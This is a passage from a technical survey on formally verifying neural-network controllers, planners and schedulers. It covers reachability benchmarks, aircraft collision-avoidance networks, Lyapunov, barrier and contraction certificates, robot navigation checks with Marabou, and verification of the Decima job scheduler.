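The navigation benchmark tests whether the training method can make a controller easier to verify. A robot has to avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and end in a goal region. Two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, face this same requirement. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights based on individual states. The other was trained on a small set of states around each state, with the weights adjusted to suit the whole set.

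CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could prove only the robust one safe. The plant, network size and requirement were the same for both controllers, so the difference must come from the training.

The scalar loop suggests why. Consider this network:

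u = 3 · ReLU(−x) − 3 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x + 10) − 20

As long as x is above −10, it computes −x, like the original. But its weights on the first two neurons are three times as large, which triples the error from their linear bounds. The command now lies within 1.5 of −x instead of 0.5, so the bound on the state is multiplied by 1.25 each step instead of 0.75. The method that proves the original safe therefore fails on this controller, even though the two behave identically. Training on sets discourages large weights that cancel each other out, because they widen the computed output sets.

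A network that is easy to verify is not necessarily safe, and a controller labelled "more robust" still needs a safety proof. In the double pendulum benchmark, three tools found that the "more robust" controller violated its requirement, while two proved that the "less robust" one met its own. The more robust controller had the stricter requirement, so these results are not evidence against robust training.

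### ACAS Xu: safe networks, unsafe system

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the clearest case of a closed loop that failed even though people had studied its networks for years. An early prototype chose its advice from a large lookup table, which engineers compressed into 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and used it to prove several properties of these networks. The networks then became a standard test for verifiers. By 2022, the method of Kochdumper and colleagues settled each of five typical cases in under half a second.

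None of those properties covered whether the aircraft would collide. In 2022, Bak and Tran checked this by working backwards from collisions. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that a single network run gives the advice for a whole cell. Starting from the collision states, their program stepped back one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network's advice would have led to the collision. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, a finer grid may remove false alarms or reveal a real collision.

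This search produced the collisions described earlier and the proof for the rounded system at a narrow range of speeds. The collisions are faults of the compressed early prototype, so they do not show that the lookup table or later versions are unsafe.

The method also avoids most of the difficulty of analysing a network, since it only runs the network on grid points. This is practical because few variables describe the encounter. It would be impractical for the quadrotor, where ten grid values for each of twelve states would make a trillion grid points.

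### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark, advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given a second earlier, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. At the start, the intruder aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for the next ten seconds.

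The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the advice. The tools simplify this by assuming either that the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
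| 22.5 | safe | violation |
| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agrees on the four with the middle response. Most took less than a third of a second.

No advice from the networks could have prevented the violations at the two highest descent rates. The strongest upward acceleration that the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the pilot applies that acceleration at once, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, which is inside the limit. At 22.5 feet per second, the same acceleration would have kept the aircraft more than 105 feet away, so that violation does result from the advice and the pilot's weaker response to it.

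The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally and are still 15 seconds away after ten seconds, so the violations do not mean that they nearly collide. A verdict of "safe" with the worst response does not quite cover every pilot, because a different acceleration now can change the advice a second later. Each verdict is correct for the case that the tool analysed, but someone approving such a system would have to ask for a starting set from which safety is possible and a proof that covers all responses.

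### Controllers that use a camera

When a neural network controller works from camera images, no equation gives its exact input for a given state. The plant equations predict where an aircraft will be on a taxiway, but not exactly which pixels its camera will record there.

One remedy is to put an image-generating network in front of the controller, as in the taxiing benchmark from the network competition. The closed-loop calculation then goes from position to image to command to the next position. This keeps the link between position and command, but the verifier has to bound both networks at every step. The proof also covers only the images the generator can produce, which might not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

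Another remedy is to replace the camera and its network with a bound on their error. In the scalar loop, suppose a vision network estimates x to within 0.2 and the controller responds to the estimate. Then

x' = 0.5x − 0.5e, with e between −0.2 and 0.2

A start between −1 and 1 now leads to a bound of 0.225 on the position after five steps, and this bound never falls below 0.2. The calculation is simple and does not involve the vision network. It does depend on the bound on the estimation error, which usually comes from test pictures. The proof therefore shows that the system is safe only if the estimate is always within 0.2 of the true position. An engineer can check this condition during operation only with a second source of information about the position.

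### From the plant model to the plant

Every result so far concerns equations that model a plant. The ARCH-COMP airplane, for example, has a mass of 1 and flies under a gravity of 1. Those values are harmless in a software test, but applying a proof to a real plant requires evidence that the model is accurate enough. The gap between model and plant is wider when the model is itself a trained network, as in the recurrent systems that Zhang and Xu analyse.

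No model is exact, so engineers add a disturbance to the equations and choose its range to cover the model's errors. Conformance testing sets that range from measurements. For the tank, the model becomes

x' = x + 3 − 0.5u + w

Engineers record the temperature and fan setting over many minutes and calculate w for each one. If the model predicts 41.0 degrees and the thermometer shows 41.4, then w was 0.4. If all the values of w lie between −0.3 and 0.4, the engineers can repeat the safety proof with w anywhere in that range. A tank between 30 and 40 degrees is then at most 38.4 degrees a minute later, and a tank above 40 cools by at least 1.6 degrees a minute. A tank that starts at 50 degrees or below therefore still never passes 60.

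Many plants have unmeasured states, so engineers cannot calculate w minute by minute. Instead, they take each recorded run, compute the reachable sets for the same start and the same commands, and look for the smallest disturbance range for which every measurement lies inside its set. Sensor error needs its own range. If even one measurement lies outside its set, the model with its current ranges does not describe the plant.

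The range must be wide enough to cover the real plant, or the proof does not apply to it. But a wider range makes the enclosures grow faster, and if it is too wide, the proof may fail for a plant that is safe. The tank example has plenty of margin, because the argument works for any w below 2. With w at 2.2, the tank would warm by 0.2 degrees a minute even at full fan speed. It would take 50 minutes to climb from 50 to 60 degrees, so a proof for the next half hour would succeed and one for the next two hours would fail.

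Measurements can show that a disturbance range is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough. Data recorded in winter may contain no value of w above 0.4, even though w reaches 1 on a hot afternoon or when a fan is clogged. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording the plant under the worst conditions they can arrange and setting aside some runs to test the fitted range. They can also widen the range beyond the measured values, provided the safety proof still succeeds. A fault that changes the plant itself, such as a fan that stops turning, would require an impractically wide range, so it needs a separate analysis and its own protection.

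## Proving safety for all time

A reachability proof covers a fixed number of turns of the control loop, and a plant that runs for months needs a proof that covers far more. A controller that reads its sensors once a minute goes round the loop more than half a million times a year, but only one of the ARCH-COMP tools could handle the 500 turns of the cart benchmark. Extending the proof to a longer fixed period still wouldn't guarantee safety afterwards, because a plant can drift slowly towards danger, as the tank did with an extra 2.2 degrees a minute.

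### Sets that the system cannot leave

An invariant set, such as all tank temperatures up to 60 degrees, makes it possible to prove safety forever by checking a single step. A complete safety proof needs three facts:

- Every starting state is in the set.
- One step from any state in the set ends in the set.
- The set contains no unsafe state.

In the scalar loop x' = x + 0.5u, where the network computes u = −x, linear bounds put the next state between −0.75 and 0.75 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The new range lies inside the old one, so the range from −1 to 1 is invariant. The bounds leave a margin of 0.25 at each end, so the proof also covers a disturbance of up to 0.25 at every step, although the loop itself would tolerate 0.5.

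*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits the one-step check into two parts, one for the network and one for the plant. A network verifier finds the range of commands the network can issue from a piece of the set. An SMT solver then checks that those states and commands always lead back into the set. If the check fails, the program cuts the piece in two and tries again.

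In the scalar loop, the first attempt fails because states and commands between −1 and 1 allow a next state of 1.5. Cutting the range of states at zero gives an upper piece with states from 0 to 1 and commands from −1 to 0, so the next state is between −0.5 and 1. The lower piece is its mirror image. Two pieces are therefore enough to prove the loop safe forever, although a reachability calculation with a hundred such pieces failed after fifteen steps. The error does not build up because the check covers only one step.

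Zhou and Tripakis tried this on controllers that steer an object across a flat area, with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. Their program reached an answer in under six seconds for each of the 18 cases, while the SMT solver alone timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons a layer. In one case, the program found that the proposed set was not invariant. The network may still be safe, because the object can leave that set and remain inside the slightly larger safe region. They had to supply the set by hand, which was easy for a rectangle in two dimensions.

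### Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates

A certificate function replaces the hand-drawn set with a formula. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the plant is from its target state x*, in a sense chosen to suit the plant. If g(x) is the next state with the controller in the loop, the conditions are

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

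For the tank, V can be the temperature's distance from 36 degrees. A tank at 50 degrees has V = 14 and cools to 48 in a minute, which lowers V to 12. Between 22 and 50 degrees, V falls by at least a seventh every minute, so κ is 1/7 and V must be below 1 after 18 minutes. This proves that the tank meets the earlier requirement to come within a degree of 36 in the first 20 minutes and stay there, now with no time limit. The tank actually takes only 7 minutes to get within a degree.

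A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it settles at its target. If V falls throughout the set of states where V is below some level ρ, that set is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

A disturbance can push V up again. Li and colleagues show that the state still never leaves the set if the disturbance adds at most v to V at each step and v/κ is no more than ρ. With ρ = 14 and κ = 1/7, the condition holds for v up to 2 degrees a minute, the same limit as before. At the measured 0.4 degrees a minute, v/κ is only 2.8.

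A barrier function B proves safety without proving that the plant settles. In discrete time, its conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(g(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

The states with B ≤ 0 form the invariant set. For the tank, B = x − 60 is enough. When the state includes several quantities, a barrier function can describe a curved set that boxes would fit poorly. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct commands during operation, but here they are used only to prove safety.

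These conditions apply only when the controller takes a reading, so a separate calculation has to bound the system's motion between readings. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses a continuous-time version, in which B must be falling wherever it equals zero. This version covers every moment, but it assumes continuous rather than sampled feedback.

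A contraction certificate is a measure of distance, called a metric, under which any two runs of the same system move closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step. It is useful when the target moves, as when a drone follows a path, because it doesn't require a single fixed target state. Between 30 and 40 degrees, the tank contracts under ordinary distance. For example, two tanks at 34 and 38 degrees reach 35 and 37 a minute later. Above 40 degrees, both tanks cool by 2 degrees a minute, so the gap between them stays the same and ordinary distance cannot be used to prove contraction.

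### From a certificate to a network property

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start from a box of inputs, while the states with V below ρ usually form a curved set. Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing a box around the set and rewriting the Lyapunov condition. For every x in the box, at least one of these must be true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the set and doesn't matter.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), and g(x) is in the box.

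g(x) must stay in the box because V can decrease even as a state near a corner moves out of the box, into a region nobody has checked. Li and colleagues warn that the simpler approach of requiring V to decrease throughout the box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists, because V often does not decrease at the corners.

The verifier then bounds the controller, the plant equations and V together as one formula. A continuous-time certificate also needs the gradient of V, so the tool adds the gradient calculation to the formula. Where the set meets the edge of the box, the verifier must also show that the system does not move outwards.

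The target state is difficult to handle because V does not change there, so a bound with even a tiny error allows V to rise. In the scalar loop, the linear bounds over the whole range allow a next state as large as 0.5|x| + 0.25, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.5. Splitting the range removes the error in this loop. But some piece always contains the target, and in a plant with curved equations the bounds on that piece are rarely exact.

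Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small central set in continuous time and prove that every run enters it and stays there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) argues for defining the omitted set by a level of V rather than as a rectangle, because the proof then still gives a guarantee inside it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) claims to prove stability all the way to the target. For most plants, the difference hardly matters if the central set is smaller than the sensor error.

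### The learner-verifier cycle

Someone still has to find V or B. Experts can write one down for a simple plant, but for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller it is often easier to train another neural network as the certificate. Training alone proves nothing, because it checks only sampled states. Researchers therefore alternate between training and verification:

1. Train a candidate until the conditions hold at all the sampled states.
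2. Ask a verifier for any state in the region that violates them.
3. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, add the violating state to the training data and return to the first step.

For the fan network with the narrow dip at 44.5 degrees, V could be the distance of the tank's temperature from 36 degrees. If the samples are whole degrees, V falls at every sample above 36. The verifier then returns 44.5 degrees as a counterexample, because the fan drops to 1 there and the tank warms to 47, which raises V from 8.5 to 11.

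No choice of V will work, because at 44⅓ degrees the fan runs at 6 and removes exactly the 3 degrees that the process adds. A tank at that temperature stays there and never reaches 36. The cycle can succeed only if the learner may also change the controller. The same network still has a barrier function, x − 60, because the dip does not let the temperature exceed the limit.

This example also shows why a failed search is hard to interpret. There may be no certificate, the learner may not have found one yet, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove that a correct candidate is correct. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) removes the third possibility for one class of certificates by giving a necessary and sufficient condition for correctness.

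Many studies use dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, as the verifier. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used it to prove that a learned controller for a three-state system can hold an iron ball in the air at a set height. But *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that dReal reached its one-hour time limit in two of four trials with a pendulum and three of four with a third-order system. The paper's method, which limits how steeply the certificate network's output can change, succeeded in every pendulum trial. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also finds that SMT solvers perform poorly on deep certificate networks.

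### Training the controller and certificate together

Zhao and colleagues trained both the controller and the barrier function from the start. In one task, the controller steered a car along a straight line, and the two state variables were the car's distance from the line and its error in direction. The controller network had 5 hidden neurons and the barrier network had 10. The program sampled a grid of 65,536 states and penalised the two networks for each sample that violated a barrier condition. An SMT solver then checked the result. The controllers usually kept the system safe but could be poor at other things, such as settling on the line, so the team added terms to the training loss.

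Certified training penalises a verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states. The verifier α,β-CROWN calculates its bounds with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so training can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. If the bound for a box stays too loose, the program splits the box. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a controller for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor was five times faster to verify after certified training than after training on counterexamples.

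Researchers disagree about how well certified training works. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) argues that it is often too conservative or gives no formal guarantee, and favors the learner-verifier cycle. But the two approaches are compatible. Li and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to certified training, and a full verification run can then check the result of either approach.

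Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, used certified training on a quadrotor with ten states. They trained a controller and a contraction metric together, both neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They enlarged the training region until the proof covered the whole target region. This took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The result guarantees that the distance between two flights shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second, which halves it about every seven seconds.

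Part of their improvement comes from rearranging the contraction condition so that it repeats fewer quantities. In a one-dimensional example, the usual form gave a range of −5.75 to 1.5, while the rearranged form gave −5 to 0 for the same inputs, which proves that the value is never positive.

Earlier work on verifying contraction used much smaller systems. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) claims the first verified neural metric for a pendulum under a neural network controller, and *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) also tests its method on a pendulum.

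The quadrotor guarantee holds only while the flights, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the verified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that they do, so the result does not prove safety for all time. Some of their simulated flights left the region, although they came back. The method also places no limit on the commands, whereas real motors have limited power. The team leaves both problems to future work.

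### Proving a control envelope once

Teuber and colleagues reuse proofs that control engineers already have instead of training a certificate. In their method, VerSAILLE, a control envelope is the rule that defines which commands are safe. An engineer proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs and differential equations together. The proof can therefore cover a digital controller that acts at least once every T seconds on a plant that changes continuously.

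Suppose a car is 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, the car in front keeps a constant speed, and the controller acts once a second. The envelope includes only actions that leave enough room to avoid a collision by braking fully after the next second. If the car holds its speed, it closes 10 metres of the gap in that second and another 10 while braking fully. This exceeds the 15 metres available, so holding speed is outside the envelope. The network may choose any braking rate from about 2.2 to 5 metres per second squared.

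The tool ModelPlex turns the proven envelope into a formula that specifies which commands are permitted in each state. If a network verifier shows that the network satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

The formula is often nonlinear and joins many conditions with "and" and "or", so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle it. Mosaic encloses each curved limit between straight ones and divides the inputs into regions, each giving a question that an ordinary verifier can answer. On the aircraft problem, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

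A counterexample to a straight-line limit may be a false alarm, because the true limit is curved. But around any counterexample the ReLU network is a single linear formula, so Mosaic can replace the network with that formula and use an SMT solver to check the true limit. This step makes the method complete, and the solver handles only a few input variables instead of hundreds of neurons.

For cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list every region with a counterexample. The team also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because rare gusts could make it fail.

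The larger test used networks for vertical collision avoidance, which have 270 ReLUs each and are bigger than those in the ARCH-COMP benchmark. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of these networks, again one for each previous piece of advice, and assumed that the other aircraft was flying level. They proved that two were safe, the ones used after the advice "do not climb" and "do not descend". One of these proofs needed the exact SMT step.

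The other six networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. Listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. An envelope can be stricter than necessary, so a command outside it does not always cause an accident, but the team also worked out actual near-collisions. In one, the network's advice changes from climb to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

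The two "safe" verdicts do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". A less thorough search also found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was not in level flight.

### How far the proofs reach

The table compares the results that have a stated size and time.

| System | What the proof establishes | States | Region covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object (Zhou and Tripakis) | It never leaves the region | 2 | 0.7 by 0.4 units | Up to 5.2 seconds |
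| Aircraft, two safe networks (Teuber and colleagues) | The advice never leads to a near-collision | 3 | Height difference up to 8,000 feet, vertical speed up to 100 feet per second, 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet | 17 and 21 minutes |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Flights converge while inside the region | 10 | Positions within 10 metres, speeds within 5 metres per second, tilt within 22.5 degrees | 11 minutes, including training |

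The aircraft region applies only to starting states inside the envelope's invariant, but it covers a large part of the operating range, whereas the reachability proofs for cars and drones started from tiny sets. Other certificates cover much less than the controller can handle. For the levitated ball, the learned function decreases over a larger area than any invariant set the team could fit into the region it checked. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) narrows this gap by enlarging the certified region step by step after training, without retraining the networks, but leaves systems with more states to future work.

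Most of these methods still work only for systems with a few states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which handles plants with random disturbances, outperforms earlier work but reaches only five dimensions. The quadrotor method has to check 2ⁿ matrices for n states, which is 1,024 for ten states, over a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. These methods therefore probably cannot verify a chemical process with dozens of interacting temperatures, pressures and concentrations unless engineers can split it into smaller parts.

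The envelope route shifts the difficulty from computing to control theory. Researchers have already proved many of the well-studied rules for safe motion in aircraft and cars. A distillation column may have no such rule, and finding one could take longer than training the controller.

A controller trained without a certificate in mind is also hard to certify, because often no certificate exists. Teuber and colleagues say that the shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time is now the main obstacle to further case studies. Joint training avoids this problem, but only when the controller can be replaced. The operator of a plant like Yokkaichi would have to replace a controller that has worked well for years with one that has no record.

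Finally, a proof for "all time" holds only as long as the model and its disturbance range remain correct. Over several years a fan wears, pipes clog and the raw material changes, so this assumption is harder to defend than for a five-second manoeuvre. A brief violation need not be serious. If an unexpected surge of heat takes the tank from 36 to 41 degrees in one minute, the tank is still inside the invariant set, and the guarantee applies again from there once the disturbance returns to its normal range. A lasting change, such as a worn fan that removes only 2.9 degrees a minute at full speed, makes the proof invalid even while the temperature still looks normal. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking the certificate around the current state during operation instead of proving it everywhere in advance.

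## Checking networks that plan motion or schedule work

Some networks in a plant choose a route for a mobile robot, a path for an arm or the next job for a machine. Other controllers carry out these decisions by operating the valves and motors.

A low-level controller's task can usually be stated as two requirements. As Akinwande and colleagues define them, every run must enter the goal set at some step, and no run may enter the unsafe set at any step. Both sets are fixed for such a controller, but for a robot crossing a warehouse, the unsafe set depends on where the pallets are, so the requirements must hold for every layout the robot may meet. A scheduler's input also varies, because its queue changes length as jobs arrive. Reaching the goal is also harder to take for granted, since a robot could avoid every collision by turning on the spot forever without making its delivery.

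### Navigation without a map

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked networks that steer a Turtlebot 3, a small, fairly cheap research robot. Seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest object up to a metre away. Each network takes these seven distances and the direction and distance of the target as inputs. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and chooses one of three actions: move forward, turn 30 degrees left or turn 30 degrees right.

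The collision property is easier to write because the robot has no map. Almost any combination of sensor readings could occur in some room, so the property is written over sensor readings rather than room layouts. If the beam ahead shows an obstacle too close for the robot to move forward, and the other beams show space to turn, the network must not output the forward action. Two more properties cover an obstacle slightly to the left or right.

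A loop involves more than one decision. Suppose the robot turns left, and the new readings make it turn right. It then has its original readings again, and because the network always gives the same output for the same input, the robot will swing back and forth forever. To find such a loop, the verifier needs a rule relating each set of readings to the previous one. The team set the angle between adjacent beams equal to the angle of one turn, so after a right turn the readings (l₁, …, l₇) become (l₂, …, l₈), and only l₈ is new. Checking for a back-and-forth loop takes two copies of the network in one query. A robot that keeps turning the same way comes full circle after twelve turns, so checking for that loop takes twelve copies, or 384 ReLUs instead of the 32 in one copy.

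Queries with more copies of the network took longer to check. The verifier, Marabou, usually resolved collision queries in seconds, back-and-forth loops in minutes and full circles in a few hours. About 29% of the full-circle queries were still unresolved after 12 hours.

The team trained 780 networks with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept only those that reached the target in at least 96% of their training runs.

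| Training algorithm | Networks that can collide | Networks with a back-and-forth loop | Full-circle queries that found a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

The last column leaves out the queries that Marabou did not settle. Of the 780 networks, 778 violated at least one of the six properties. They could still have high success rates because a verifier can show a violation with a single set of readings, which a training run may never produce. The training score may also have encouraged loops. A robot lost 1 point for a collision and 0.001 for each step, so a thousand wasted turns carried the same penalty as one crash.

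### Choosing among trained networks

Amir and colleagues used these results to select a network rather than approve an existing one. Two networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The team then measured how cautious each was by searching for the shortest distance to an obstacle at which it would still move forward. One needed twice as much space as the other, so it would probably take longer routes and might never reach a target next to a wall.

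Selecting a network by proof has an advantage over selecting one by testing, because a proof covers all the readings in the property, whereas the best of 780 networks in a test may just have been lucky. A faster, gradient-based search found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. However, selection works only if the pool contains a good network. Here only one network in 390 was good, so a team that trained ten would probably have found none.

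Further training did not reliably help. The team saved each network at five stages of training, and in 21 cases a DDQN network that avoided full-circle loops at one stage no longer did at a later one. This happened once with PPO. An engineer who resumes training therefore has to repeat the proofs.

Amir and colleagues ran flawed networks on the physical robot and confirmed that they misbehaved. The proofs for the two good networks cover only the next step and loops on the spot, so they don't rule out a robot driving round the same block of shelves forever. Half a metre from the robot, neighbouring sensor beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected.

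### A tube around the plan

Another approach leaves the planner unverified and proves something about the controller that follows the plan. Suppose a cart's tracking controller halves its distance e from the planned path at each step, while bumps and wheel slip add up to 10 centimetres:

e' = 0.5e + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1 metres

If e is within 0.2 metres of zero, so is e'. The cart therefore stays within 0.2 metres of any path that it can follow, and these positions form a tube around the path. A cart 0.8 metres wide needs a clear lane of 1.2 metres. If the lane is clear, the plan is safe, whether it came from a small network, a large one or a person.

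The planner has to meet the conditions of the proof. Each new plan must start within 20 centimetres of the cart's true position, and a bound proved for plans at walking pace doesn't cover plans at twice that speed. The tube also doesn't guarantee that the planner will find a route, and if every plan it produces is too tight, the cart stays where it is.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe older methods that compute such tubes in advance, mostly for controllers given by a fixed formula. Their own tool computes a tube for each candidate plan while the robot is operating. It starts from a small box around the robot's estimated state and pushes the box through a learned model of the motion, using CROWN-style linear bounds. A graphics processor does this for many candidate plans in parallel. The planner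 then picks the plan with the lowest total of

task cost + C × violation

where the violation measures how far the tube breaks a safety constraint.

This penalty discourages unsafe plans without forbidding them. If C is 100, a plan with a task cost of 10 and a violation of 0.02 has a total of 12, so it beats a plan with no violation and a task cost of 14. Anyone relying on the tube needs a separate rule that rejects such a plan before the robot moves. The tool also computes the plan's tube and the tracking controller's tube separately, so an engineer still has to show that the plan's tube leaves enough room for the controller's. Both tubes are only as reliable as the motion model, so Shen and Chou suggest enlarging them by a measured bound on the model's error.

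Their results for a simulated arm with ten joints show how loose the tubes can be. The team computed where the end of the arm could be during the next second if the speed of each joint was uncertain by 0.1 radians per second.

| Method | Width | Height | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 random runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| Tube, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| Tube, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

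Random runs can miss extreme positions, so the true region lies between the first row and the last. Even with 512 pieces, the planner may avoid an area up to 2.2 times larger than necessary, which could rule out every useful path in a crowded work cell. The tubes were tighter for six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, averaging 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled region. For longer flights, though, 42% of the tubes for a quadrotor's tracking controller became infinite, and splitting reduced this only to 24%.

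Shen and Chou also trained their models to produce narrow tubes, much like the set-based training that made the navigation benchmark easier to verify. In simulations with large disturbances, planning with tubes and these models succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models. In one failure, the ordinary planner placed a pushing tool too close to a T-shaped block, touched the block by accident and could not recover.

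Analysing the planner can be very difficult, and a tube makes it unnecessary. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, analyse a planner that contains no neural network but improves its plan by gradient descent before every command. They treat each improvement as an extra iteration of the control loop. For a cart balancing a pole, five seconds of operation include 400 of these extra iterations, and the formula for a single gradient has more than 31,000 terms.

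### Job schedulers

A scheduler's queue has no fixed size, so an ordinary feedforward network is a poor fit. Decima, a scheduler for computing clusters, uses a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between connected items. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which need the results of others. The network scores every available stage, and the system starts the one with the highest score. The surrounding software limits the choice to available stages, so engineers don't have to prove that the network will never start a stage before its inputs exist.

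Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether the owner of a job that is not next in line can get Decima to choose it by exaggerating how much work it involves. They let the owner multiply the stated duration and number of tasks by up to 20, a far larger change than those used in image robustness. Decima may change its decision, as long as it doesn't choose that owner's job. A factory would want the same protection against a sales team that pads the processing times of its own orders.

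Decima has 140 layers when written out as an ordinary network. The number of nonlinear neurons depends on the queue, and is typically about 5,800 for five jobs and about 11,000 for ten. The usual forward bounds become very loose over so many layers.

Wu and colleagues tighten these bounds by also working backwards from the violation. In the two-neuron example with the limit of 2.5, the SMT solver had to assume that each neuron was off before ruling that out. Working backwards avoids this step. If the output exceeds 2.5 and neither neuron can exceed 2, each must be above 0.5, so both are on, which leads to the same contradiction as before. For Decima, the tool repeats the forward and backward passes, then sends the remaining cases to an exact solver.

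| Queue | Problems | Solved with forward bounds | Solved with repeated forward and backward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs | 66 | 26 | 49 |
| 10 jobs | 232 | 207 | 226 |

Each problem had a one-hour time limit. Most of the answers were proofs, but Wu and colleagues report 20 counterexamples, so a user can sometimes gain by lying. Their counts of proved, disproved and unknown problems add up to 305 rather than 298, so at least one count is slightly wrong. They chose moments when two jobs had nearly equal scores, so these figures do not measure how often lying would work in practice.

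A lie may also benefit the liar several decisions later, so the team checked sequences of five decisions, with exaggeration of up to 10 times. A rough method that did not keep track of the earlier decisions in a sequence ran about three times faster than the precise method, but it included many impossible sequences. In one case it examined 203 when only two were possible. On the 30 starting queues where this made a difference, the precise method proved 22 safe from cheating and found a successful cheat in the other 8. The rough method proved 19 safe and could not confirm any cheats.

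Each proof covers one queue and lets only one job's figures vary. Wu and colleagues note that there are finitely many possible job graphs below a given size, so a program could in principle check them all, but they leave this to future work. The property also protects only against cheating, so an order could wait forever behind honest competitors without violating it.

### Discrete action policies

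Many planning problems have states that can be described with whole numbers, such as the number of parts in a buffer or the position of a truck. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) verify networks for such problems by grouping the states according to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates.

Suppose a buffer between two machines has room for 9 parts. At each step, a network either fills it, which adds one or two parts, or drains it, which removes one. The network fills the buffer when it holds 6 parts or fewer and drains it at 7 or 8, but a flaw in training makes the network fill the buffer at 9. The buffer starts with at most 3 parts.

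The first predicate is "10 or more parts", which means an overflow. A solver looks for any state from 0 to 9 in which the network's choice causes an overflow, and it finds 9. This could be a false alarm, because the buffer may never hold 9 parts. Adding the predicate "9 or more parts" gives three groups: 0 to 8, exactly 9, and overflow. The buffer could move from the first group to the second only if the network filled it at 7 or 8, but the network drains it there. The buffer therefore never reaches 9 or overflows.

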